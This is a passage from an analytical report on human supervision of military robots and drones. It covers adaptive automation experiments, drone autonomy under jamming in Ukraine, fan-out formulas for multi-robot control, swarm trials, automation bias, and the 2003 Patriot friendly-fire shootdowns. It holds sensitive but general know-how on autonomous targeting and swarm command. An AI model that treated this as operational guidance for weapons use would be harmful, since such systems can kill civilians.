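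Some experimental evidence supports the use of plays. In *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance* (2005), people directed up to eight simulated robots in games of capture the flag, using plays, manual waypoints or both. The flexible interface improved performance. But a game has fixed rules and a limited number of useful plays. In combat, there may be no play that fits, and an operator who has relied on plays for months may be out of practice at planning by hand.

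### An experiment with automation that adapts

With plays, the operator decides how much to delegate. The 2009 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues tested the alternative, in which software decides when the operator needs help.

Sixteen young adults each carried out twelve five-minute reconnaissance missions in a simulator, with one drone and one ground robot. They had to identify 20 targets in the drone's view, deal with seven stops by the ground robot, respond to their own call sign on the radio, and answer questions about the situation. They also had to press a key whenever a unit's icon moved on the map. In an earlier experiment with the same simulator, participants noticed only 35 percent of such moves while working with the drone, and 13 percent while a flashing bar signalled that the ground robot had stopped.

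The researchers compared three arrangements. In the manual arrangement, participants had no help. In the static arrangement, software took over target identification halfway through every mission. In the adaptive arrangement, the software took over at the same point only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four icon moves.

| Measure | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
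| Icon moves noticed after the halfway point | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Situation questions answered correctly after the halfway point | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload, as participants rated it from 0 to 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Automating target identification helped by freeing attention for the map, even though the software did nothing to the map itself. Adaptive help improved detection of icon moves by about 35 percent over static help, but the difference on the situation questions was not statistically significant.

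There is reason to doubt the advantage of adaptation. In the adaptive missions, almost everyone fell below the threshold, so the software came on in 60 of the 64 missions. Participants in the static and adaptive missions therefore received nearly the same help at the same moment. Parasuraman and colleagues attribute the benefit to giving help when a person needs it, but that can't easily explain such a large difference in results between two nearly identical treatments. The experiment needs repeating with a threshold that more people pass.

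The trigger was also crude. Participants got help if they noticed one of four moves but not if they noticed two, so one lucky glance could determine whether they got it. The software never returned the task to the participant after taking over, so the experiment did not test the handover from software to human, which is the most dangerous kind of change.

### Why sudden handback fails

Software tends to give up control when the situation has become too difficult for it, so the person who takes over gets the hardest part of the task with the least preparation. *When Context Dominates* (2026) explains that drivers of automated cars who do something else while travelling can lose track of their surroundings and respond more slowly. To take over, they have to work out what is happening, understand the request and physically return to the controls.

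Most of the evidence on control transitions comes from cars. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on the subject in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They measured takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Across 520 cases in earlier research, the average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers are much slower than average, so a system designed around the average gives many people too little time.

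A robot moving at 5 metres per second would cover about 14 metres in 2.72 seconds and 99 metres in 19.79 seconds. Both figures may be too low for a remote operator, who sees delayed video through a narrow field of view and may have been watching another robot, but military operators have training that ordinary drivers lack. Liang and colleagues found that takeover times on real roads can differ a lot from those in simulators. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four car makers, the average time was only 1.14 seconds.

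A person can respond quickly without understanding the situation. A driver who gets very little warning, for example, may grab the wheel at once and swerve too hard. More warning generally helps, but if a request to take over comes long before the problem, drivers can mistake it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose predicting how long a particular driver will need and adding a margin, though they say the approach needs more research.

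Ground robots have an advantage during a handover because most can stop. In its recovery state, the supply robot stays still until the operator has seen recent images, checked its position and accepted control. The software remains responsible for the robot until then, so there is no gap in control. Where stopping would expose the robot to fire, the software needs another safe action that it can continue for as long as a slow operator might take to accept control. An aircraft, for instance, could circle if it has enough fuel.

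### Automation added under jamming

The war in Ukraine has tested lost-link behaviour on a larger scale than any laboratory could. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the link to the operator as the shared weakness of today's uncrewed systems, most of which crash or drift off course without it.

Both armies have responded by automating one function at a time. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that they were adding machine learning for specific, predictable jobs, because software for these needs less computing power and data. According to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN (2026), in *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation of Russian weapons, the functions build on one another:

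1. The drone finds its way without satellites by comparing camera images with the ground. American Tomahawk cruise missiles already did something similar in the 1980s.
2. The drone keeps heading for a target that an operator has chosen, even if the target moves and the link fails.
3. The drone detects and classifies possible targets by itself, and in theory a person confirms the choice.
4. The drone searches an area for certain kinds of target and attacks without confirmation.

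The second function deals with the most common problem, which is losing the signal near the target. Jammers often protect the target, and trees or buildings can block the signal to a low-flying drone in the last seconds of its approach. An operator who has already picked the target has little left to decide by then.

US weapons have a similar function. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, could pursue a selected target after losing their data link. Operators did most of the flying and gave up control only for the final dive. The drones that Ukraine used against Russian airfields in Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, had more autonomy. Operators chose the final groups of targets on screen, but each drone could correct its course after losing the signal and rank the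 targets it saw.

According to Molfar and AIN, moving from the third function to the fourth requires no new technology, only a decision to stop asking for confirmation. They argue that even a 25 percent error rate would not deter an attacker, because cheap drones are so numerous. That error rate may not matter much to the attacker's results, but using more drones also produces more errors, and some drones will hit people who were never targets.

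Armies added each function in this sequence when jamming made it necessary, rather than following a plan to widen autonomy in stages. The standard for each function was low, because the drone would otherwise have missed.

### Hit rates with and without automation

The most widely quoted figures come from Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. It puts the share of drones that successfully engage their targets at around 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and around 70 to 80 percent with it. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need almost seven drones per hit without the software and fewer than two with it.

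"Navigation" here mostly means flying the last part of the route. Euromaidan Press's *We try anything that can kill more Russians* reports that the software flies the final 100 to 1,000 metres. This is plausible, because jamming and shaky piloting do the most harm there.

The numbers are rough. The report describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, but its own ranges imply 3.5 to 8 times. It also notes that precision is not very high and that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target. A near miss with a large warhead may be enough for them, but it is not the same as hitting a particular hatch on a tank. Breaking Defense (2025) repeated the figures and identified Bondar as a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. Its article and the one in Euromaidan Press publicized the claim but did not provide a second measurement.

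A fair test would send drones with and without the software against similar targets, under similar jamming, with equally skilled pilots. In war, commanders may give the drones with the software to better units or save them for targets that are easy to recognise, which could make the software look more effective than it is. If they use it mainly where jamming is worst, it could look less effective. The gain may also be much larger for a beginner than for an expert, since Euromaidan Press says that the new drones need only 30 minutes' training.

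In early 2024, however, Breaking Defense reported that AI drones had made no measurable difference after more than four months of testing at the front. One analysis suggested that Russian crews had switched off the AI guidance on their Lancet munitions. The software has improved since then. CSIS's 2025 report says that the range of target recognition rose from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, so the earlier and later results could both be accurate. Final guidance probably now raises hit rates substantially, but the exact multiple is very uncertain.

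### Ground robots still depend on the link

*Defining Autonomy* describes target recognition and navigation aids as routine in Ukraine, but says ground robots still need a continuous link. Ukraine's high monthly mission counts are therefore mainly evidence that remote driving works at scale.

Rough ground is one reason, and the difference in tasks is another. A drone that loses its signal 500 metres from a tank has seconds left to fly, while a supply robot halfway to a dugout may have kilometres to go and has to arrive intact. The software that helps drones most keeps a chosen object in the centre of the picture, but it would steer a ground robot into any shell hole in its path.

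If a ground robot loses its radio link, a simple function that retraces its path may therefore be more useful than full self-driving. Retracing a path it has just driven requires much less judgement than finding a new one, and going back 200 metres may be enough to return to radio range. Shellfire can change the path in the meantime, so the robot would have to detect new obstacles and stop for them.

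### What is known about the V2U

Russia's V2U is the weapon people most often cite as fully autonomous. According to Just Security, Russia deployed this loitering munition in February 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous. It can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator, even where jamming blocks all radio control.

How far it does so in practice is less clear. *Defining Autonomy* says that nobody has fielded a system that is autonomous for a whole mission and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. Yet it calls the V2U "fully autonomous" in the same passage and later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Neither CSIS nor Just Security gives a hit rate for the V2U or says how often it chooses a target on its own. A drone that can select its own targets may still fly most missions against targets its crew picked beforehand.

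In September 2026, the Ukrainian presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov said that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in this field. RT's *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (2026) reports that he named the V2U and a new version of the Molniya, a small winged attack drone, and said Ukraine did not yet use such technology on a large scale. RT is a Russian state outlet with an obvious interest in the story. The admission is more credible because it comes from the Ukrainian side, though an adviser who wants more money for Ukrainian drones also has a reason to stress a Russian lead.

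The best-documented attack involved a Molniya drone, not a V2U. On July 6, 2026, it exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation that revealed the case. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) adds that the drone was heading for the petrol station but hit a wall.

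Ukrainian military investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and several others, and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. Wreckage can be good evidence of what a drone's software was able to do, but it is usually weaker evidence of who or what chose the target on a particular flight. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, is suitably careful in writing that the strike "may be the first case" of a Russian drone attacking entirely on its software's decisions.

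Russian officials make similar claims about Ukraine. Security sources told the state news agency TASS that Ukrainian AI drones often fly deep into Russia without an operator's control, according to Lenta.ru's *ВСУ доверили удары по России ИИ* (2026). This is consistent with Beskrestnov's account, because a drone that follows a stored route to a refinery flies for hours without an operator, even though a person chose the refinery before takeoff.

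## How many robots one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can direct effectively. It can rise when software keeps a robot working for a while without help, because the operator can use that time to look after another robot. Fan-out matters to armed forces because operators are scarce. It usually starts low. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical operations, cites a DARPA baseline of at least one operator for each military uncrewed aircraft. US civil rules also require a waiver for one person to fly more than one small drone at a time.

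### The fan-out formula

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich calculate fan-out from neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably unattended, and interaction time, which is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again.

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a supply robot drives itself for 90 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of help. Its fan-out is 90 ÷ 15 + 1 = 7. While the first robot drives unattended, the operator can help six others for 15 seconds each and return to the first just as it needs help again.

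Each robot in the example takes up 15 of every 105 seconds of the operator's time, or about 14 percent, so seven robots would keep the operator busy every second. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. An operator who stayed below that limit could supervise only four robots.

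Cummings and Mitchell also add the time a robot spends waiting for help, either because the operator is busy with another robot or because the operator has not noticed the problem:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot waits 15 seconds per cycle, the fan-out falls to 90 ÷ (15 + 15) + 1 = 4. This estimate is cautious because the operator is already working on another robot while one waits in a queue, so the formula counts some of the operator's time twice. The formula fits better when a robot is waiting because the operator hasn't noticed its problem.

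Harder terrain lowers fan-out by shortening neglect time. Olsen and Goodrich list dense obstacles, uneven ground and sensor errors among the causes. Interventions can also take longer. For example, backing a robot out of a ditch is harder than choosing between two roads. The times below are invented.

| Conditions | Neglect time | Interaction time | Fan-out with no waiting | Fan-out with 15 seconds of waiting |
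|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paved road | 90 s | 15 s | 7 | 4 |
| Track with rubble | 30 s | 15 s | 3 | 2 |
| Wet forest | 30 s | 30 s | 2 | 1 |

A high fan-out is not always useful. The first-phase goal of DARPA's RACER programme was one intervention every 2 kilometres at 18 kilometres per hour, which gives a neglect time of about 400 seconds. If each intervention took a minute, one person could supervise seven vehicles. Halving their speed would double the neglect time and raise the fan-out to 14, but the 14 vehicles would cover roughly the same total distance per hour as the original seven.

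### When several robots need help at once

Both formulas use averages, so they work best if the robots need help one after another. If the seven robots on the paved road instead need help at random moments, with the same average times, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of about 24 seconds, even if the operator never misses a request. On average, about five robots are driving, and the other two are waiting or getting help.

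Robots in the same area can also run into trouble for the same reason. If a jammer stops all seven at once, the last one waits 90 seconds for the operator. Averages are a poor guide to how many robots one person can supervise in an attack, when the robots are most likely to need help together.

Interaction time also depends on the number of robots. Olsen and Goodrich divide an intervention into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the instruction. With more robots, the operator has more to search through and remember. Understanding a robot's situation can be difficult because, for example, a front camera does not show what is behind it. They thought the effort of understanding each robot's situation probably limited fan-out the most, however capable the robots were.

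Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found that robots waited longer when operators were busier, so a waiting time measured with four robots will probably underestimate the wait with eight.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays in a simulator. Twelve people, nine of them serving officers or in officer training, each supervised four aircraft attacking air defences. The aircraft flew themselves, but the operators had to change the plans when something unexpected happened, seven times in one 30-minute session and 13 times in the other. The planning software had four versions. The simplest showed the schedule as a table, and the most automated armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

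Most of the waiting occurred because operators did not notice that an aircraft needed attention. These delays averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queueing, and accounted for 63 percent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. Including the waits cut the predicted fan-out, the number of aircraft one person can control, by 36 percent for the most automated version of the software and by up to 67 percent for the others.

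One version suggested ways to spread out busy periods, and its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked other problems. But only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain. Everyone supervised four aircraft, so the lower fan-outs are calculations rather than observed limits.

### RoboLeader

The US Army Research Laboratory tested whether a software assistant could raise the number of robots one person can supervise. In *RoboLeader* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2010), 30 people from the Orlando area each searched a simulated town for ten armed insurgents and ten homemade bombs, once with four ground robots and once with eight. The robots followed planned routes and sent back video, but people had to spot the targets themselves.

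Six times per mission, an obstacle or a new intelligence report meant a robot needed a new route. Half of the participants had to notice the need and draw the route themselves. For the other half, RoboLeader proposed a route, which they could accept or change.

| Average result | Four robots, no assistant | Four robots, RoboLeader | Eight robots, no assistant | Eight robots, RoboLeader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
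| Insurgents found, out of 10 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Bombs found, out of 10 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Score on questions about the situation | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 67 | 61 | 71 | 67 |

RoboLeader cut the average mission by about 13 percent, from 23.8 to 20.7 minutes, but did not significantly change the number of targets people found. People found fewer targets with eight robots than with four, whether or not they had RoboLeader. This is probably because RoboLeader planned routes, while the harder job was watching the video, and eight robots produced twice as much of it.

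In a later experiment, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2011) found that participants reported a higher workload under manual control than with RoboLeader. Frequent video-game players also understood the situation better, so the number of robots one person can supervise depends on the operator as well as the robots. According to a review cited in the 2010 paper, adding ground robots stops helping somewhere between four and nine or more, depending on the robots' autonomy and the surroundings.

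### One commander and a hundred vehicles

DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme aimed for much larger teams, of up to 250 air and ground robots operating in towns. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can, based on the programme's final exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and looked down on a three-dimensional model of the training town. To search a building, the commander selected the building and a tactic. Dispatch software then chose nearby vehicles with the right cameras, and each vehicle planned its own route. The team had also prepared mission plans in phases, and the commander could send out dozens of vehicles by triggering one phase. Oregon State University quotes Adams comparing the commander to a quarterback who selects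 a play and makes small adjustments.

Another interface from the programme goes further in treating the robots as a group. In *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022), the user draws a pattern on a touchscreen to show where the swarm should be, and each rover works out its own part in forming it. The user then watches the rovers spread out and draws a new pattern if necessary.

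Giving orders to groups can raise fan-out, because one 30-second order to ten robots takes only three seconds per robot. But the operator must still handle exceptions one robot at a time. If each of 100 robots needs one minute of help per hour, that makes 100 minutes of work every hour, more than one person can do.

Adams and colleagues studied two commanders over 12 shifts. Sensors recorded signs of effort such as heart rate, breathing and speech, and software estimated the commander's workload every five seconds. Only 377 of 12,181 estimates, about 3 percent, were above the threshold for overload. On the day visitors came to watch, the share was 16 percent during the first 35 minutes, as the commander tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible.

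The figure of "100 robots" counts the different vehicles the commander deployed during that shift, not the number moving at once. The team had 91 real vehicles ready, and 74 of them went out in the first 35 minutes. After the team added 30 simulated ones, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles. The largest group, with 140 real and 50 simulated vehicles, had two commanders who divided the area between them.

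The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated the visual part of the workload from a model of one person supervising one large drone. This is a serious gap in the workload figures, because visual work probably grows most when there are 100 vehicles to watch. Both commanders had helped develop the system, and soldiers with a few weeks' training might struggle more. The study is good evidence that an expert can give useful orders to a very large group, but workload estimates cannot show how well the group would fight.

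The commanders' comments are more useful for designers than the average workload. Commanders had to pick vehicles by hand when they couldn't trust the dispatch software to choose, and they found this tedious and error-prone. On one shift, the software might have launched real drones near the safety crew when the commander wanted only simulated ones. At another point, the vehicle positions on the display were at least half a minute old, which one commander described as "flying blind".

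The exercise also left out much of the work of a real attack. Printed tags stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs, and the vehicles' software could identify each one by its number, so the commander did not have to decide from a blurry image whether someone was carrying a rifle or a shovel. There was no live video, because poor images and limited bandwidth had made it of little use outdoors in earlier exercises. Adams and colleagues expect that errors in recognising real objects, or even a few video feeds, could add to the workload.

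Many other people supported the commander by swapping batteries, watching for safety problems and keeping the network running. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account by an OFFSET team, lists five roles: a commander who planned the mission, an operator who directed the swarm, an engineer who monitored its health, a field operations officer and field support staff.

### Newer trials

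In earlier DARPA work, one person directed a smaller team in conditions closer to combat. According to *GURU*, one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft in trials in the agency's CODE programme, reported in 2019, including when communications were offline and satellite navigation was unavailable. The aircraft could continue because they handled coordination and movement on board.

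*FleetScape* (2026), which tests a mixed-reality table for supervising inspection drones, is one of the few recent studies to calculate fan-out from measured times. In its pilot studies, people needed about 51 seconds to replan a drone's route and 38 seconds to deal manually with a collision warning or a loss of satellite navigation. The researchers divided the average time between interventions by the average length of an intervention, and predicted a fan-out of about ten. They then chose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones for the main experiment, to observe people below, at and above the predicted limit. Ten is plausible for inspection work, but it may not apply to drones under enemy fire.

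Military demonstrations are harder to interpret. Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations* reports an Israeli drone maker's claim that it has shown one operator controlling several aircraft. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reports that Thales has begun flight trials of a system with the same aim. *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that in November 2026 the Pentagon announced software to let one operator control a mixed group of uncrewed systems.

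That month, *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) also reported a live-fire demonstration with coordinated drone strikes and ground robots. A coordinated strike can still involve one operator per drone. Measuring fan-out requires recording how many vehicles were active at once, how often each needed help, and how many people assisted the operator.

### Why one strike drone still needs a crew

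In combat, several people often operate one machine. According to CSIS, a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike mission has a crew of three to six people for one first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its camera. The same crew can launch another drone afterwards, so this ratio applies to a mission and not a whole fleet, but it is still far from one person directing 100 vehicles.

Much of the gap arises because fan-out covers only the supervisor's interaction with the robots, while crew size includes everyone the mission needs. In the OFFSET exercise, some of the crew's jobs were automated, others were simplified, and people not counted in the ratio did the rest.

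| Job | Who does it on a strike mission | How the OFFSET exercise handled it |
|---|---|---|
| Flying or driving | A pilot for each drone | Vehicles planned their own routes and tried to resolve blockages |
| Watching sensors and jamming | An operator | Software read printed tags, and there was no live video |
| Preparing the drone | An engineer, who readies the payload | Payloads were simulated, and field staff swapped batteries |
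| Deciding to attack | A commander | The attack was simulated, so no real lives depended on the decision |

Automating only the flying would cut a crew of four to three. Those three still could not run ten drones at once, because they would have ten video feeds to watch and ten payloads to prepare. If each payload took ten minutes, one engineer would need 100 minutes to prepare all ten. More engineers could prepare the payloads in advance, but the total amount of work would be the same.

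Approving targets creates a queue as well. Suppose a commander needs 30 seconds to study the images and decide on each strike. If ten drones find targets at the same moment, the last one waits four and a half minutes for its review to begin, and in that time the target may move or civilians may arrive. Software that flew the drones faster would bring them to the queue sooner but would not shorten the wait.

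### What has to be automated first

Before one person can supervise several robots, each robot has to steer, avoid collisions and recover from ordinary trouble on its own, because a robot that needs continuous driving takes up a whole person. Recovery matters as much as steering. A robot that drives well but needs help at every fallen branch has a short neglect time, the period it can be left unattended. If a lost link stops the whole group, all the robots need the operator at once. Ukraine's ground robots still depend on a continuous link and have not reached this level of autonomy.

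The next job to automate is noticing problems. Cummings and Mitchell's results suggest that robots lose more time to problems nobody has noticed than to waiting their turn for the operator's attention. Software therefore has to detect faults, rank them by urgency and show the operator what each robot was doing when it stopped. It also has to assign vehicles to tasks reliably enough that the operator doesn't go back to choosing them by hand. Another danger is that the supervisor stops checking the software. Software that adjusts its help to the operator's workload can only partly help.

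For reconnaissance and strike missions, software must also search the sensor data. RoboLeader shows that automating routes helps little if people still have to watch every video. The software would have to discard most images and pass on the few that need a person's judgement, making so few errors that people don't have to watch the full feeds. Robots could load themselves or change their own batteries, but forces can also share a ground crew among many machines, as long as they count that crew when they claim to need fewer people.

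If a person has to approve each strike, the number of armed drones one commander can direct depends on how often targets appear and how long each decision takes. Unarmed supply robots need no strike approvals, so they are probably the best candidates for a high fan-out. If each robot drove for 20 minutes between one-minute interventions, the formula would allow 21 robots per person, or 14 to keep the supervisor below the 70 percent limit.

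## Trust, over-reliance and mistakes in human-machine teams

A person supervising a dozen robots leaves most of them unwatched most of the time and has to judge which ones need checking. In *Trust in Automation*, a widely cited 2004 review, John Lee and Katrina See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust is calibrated when the person relies on the machine about as much as its performance in that situation warrants.

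Suppose a supply robot completes 99 percent of its runs on a paved road and 70 percent in wet forest. An operator who expects 95 percent on both is slightly too cautious on the road and far too confident in the forest. In Lee and See's terms, this trust has poor resolution, because it stays the same when the robot's ability changes a lot. Trust can also be more or less specific to individual functions of the robot. The same operator may have good reason to trust the robot's steering but not its estimate of its own position.

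Too much trust leads to automation bias, in which people let the machine's output replace their own checks. They follow bad advice or miss a problem because no alarm sounded. People who trust a machine too little may ignore it or switch it off even though it works, which is called disuse. For example, an operator supervising several robots who insists on steering one by joystick along an easy road has no time to help another that is stuck in a ditch.

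### Why rarer failures can be harder to catch

Operators stay alert and in practice when a machine fails often, but not when it has worked for months without failing. Suppose a robot fails on 100 of 10,000 runs and its operator catches 95 of the failures, so five get through. An improved robot fails only ten times in the same number of runs, but the operator has stopped watching closely and catches four. Six failures now get through, one more than before, even though the robot fails a tenth as often. If the operator still caught seven of the ten, only three would get through, so whether the team does better with the improved robot depends on how far the operator's attention drops.

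A related 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues looked at how much of a job the automation did, rather than how reliably it did it. For each of 18 experiments, the researchers ranked the versions by degree of automation and by people's results, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A score of +1 means results always rose with automation, and −1 means they always fell.

| Measure | Experiments with data | Average correlation with more automation |
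|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when people had to take over after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The correlations were stronger in the six experiments that extended automation to choosing actions, at +0.68 for normal work and −0.90 after a breakdown. That suggests people should keep some role in choosing actions. But at least two of the six experiments did not measure performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 comes from at most four. The method also recorded only whether a difference was statistically significant, so it can't show how many failures people would miss.

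In one weapons experiment, reported in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), the computer found and identified targets, while people acting as pilots made the final decision to release a weapon. These participants responded faster on a monitoring task than people working with full automation.

Researchers disagree about whether the effect applies to trained professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that these four give little support for the trade-off. In one of them, with working air traffic controllers, more automation made no difference on any measure. Jamieson and Skraaning then tested licensed nuclear power crews in a full-scale simulator (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2019). With more automation, the crews were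 more aware of the situation and handled failures no worse.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defended their meta-analysis by noting that a plant valve failed in the nuclear experiment, while the software that guided the crews through their procedures kept working. The crews therefore never had to cope with losing the software. In the awareness test, they had to identify which readings were important, not report what the readings were. They also reported feeling more out of touch as automation increased. The point about the valve is strong, and it leaves the question open for professionals, as Wickens and colleagues accept. Other results favour more automation. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, found that performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation, during both disruptions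 and normal work.

A second aid does not necessarily solve the problem. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) describes an experiment in which people doing simulated air traffic control had a highly automated aid and a simpler one that highlighted aircraft. The highlighting could help people notice when only the more automated aid failed, but they did worse when both failed, apparently because they had let the highlighting direct their attention. The effects of generative AI, which gives untrained users complete answers on almost any subject, are even less clear, and *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) treats them as an open question.

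### How Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft

The best-documented military case of over-reliance involves Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's later study of what went wrong.

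Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where objects are much easier to misidentify. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told units not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step. Patriot's apparent success made the Army confident in the automatic mode, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Afterwards the Army staffed the crews with less experienced people and trained them less.

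The invasion of Iraq in 2003 was a poor match for this setting. A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Suppose the units mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. They would see about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the apparent missiles would be friendly aircraft. At one mistake in 1,000, the share would be over four-fifths. A crew could therefore be wrong to trust a particular warning even if they knew that the system rarely mistook an aircraft for a missile.

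Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was flying back to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. MIT Technology Review explains that the operators did not see the aircraft itself, only icons showing the computer's conclusions. The system also sent coded signals to prompt aircraft to identify themselves, but the Tornado gave no valid reply. The battery fired, and both crew members died.

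Accounts differ on how long the operators had. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* gives about a minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds. The British inquiry thought a delay would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the crew's training had stressed firing early. The battery was also working largely alone, without its full communications equipment, so the crew could not easily consult anyone else.

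**The F/A-18.** Commanders then wanted a second look before any shot, so they had units put their launchers on standby and left the engagement mode on automatic. This arrangement failed in early April:

1. Radar interference produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile, although no missile was there.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare.
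3. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired.
4. The interceptor, which has its own seeker, looked for a missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 nearby and destroyed it. The pilot died.

Only standby had kept the system from firing. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure, and so gave an order to fire without meaning to.

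### What the investigators found, and what changed

Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament in 2004 that no single cause was to blame for the loss of the Tornado. He listed the failure of the aircraft's identification equipment among the contributing factors. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the British inquiry also faulted Patriot's rules of engagement, firing doctrine, training and criteria for classifying targets.

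The Defense Science Board found that the coded identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and that air-defence units shared too little information. It also criticised Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic procedures as unsuited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. The task force noted that the data were often too thin to establish exact causes. Over-reliance was therefore only part of the explanation, since the same crew with the same habits might never have faced the decision if the identification signal had worked.

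Even so, according to Hawley, Patriot's culture emphasised "trusting the system without question", and the Army's own inquiry criticised training built on rote drills. Earlier tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that blamed 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles for a decline in officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

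Patriot was officially under "positive human control", but Hawley says nobody had clearly defined this requirement. In practice, it could mean little more than having someone in the seat. The operators could stop an engagement, but their screens showed the computer's conclusion, and they had no independent view of the target. They had seconds to decide, had never practised disagreeing with the system, and worked for an organisation that discouraged it. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. An Army board nevertheless recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what they were trained to do.

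Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 and the shootdowns proved him right, so he is not a neutral witness. But the task force, which had given no such warning, also called for more operator control and for changes to software, displays and training.

After the F/A-18 incident, the Air Force at first overcorrected by barring Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile can hit before permission comes, so the order made Patriot nearly useless against the threat it handled best. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop.

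The Army's later changes were more measured. It began to accept that Patriot could be wrong, added oversight to firing decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught operators to question the system's classifications. It also tried having a larger team in a coordination centre make firing decisions, instead of two people in a van. But when it tested new Patriot software in 2006, crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft in similar ways. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training courses were not much longer than before and that the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they became experts.

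Crews with modern equipment can still misidentify targets. In December 2024, a US Navy ship shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both aviators ejected safely.

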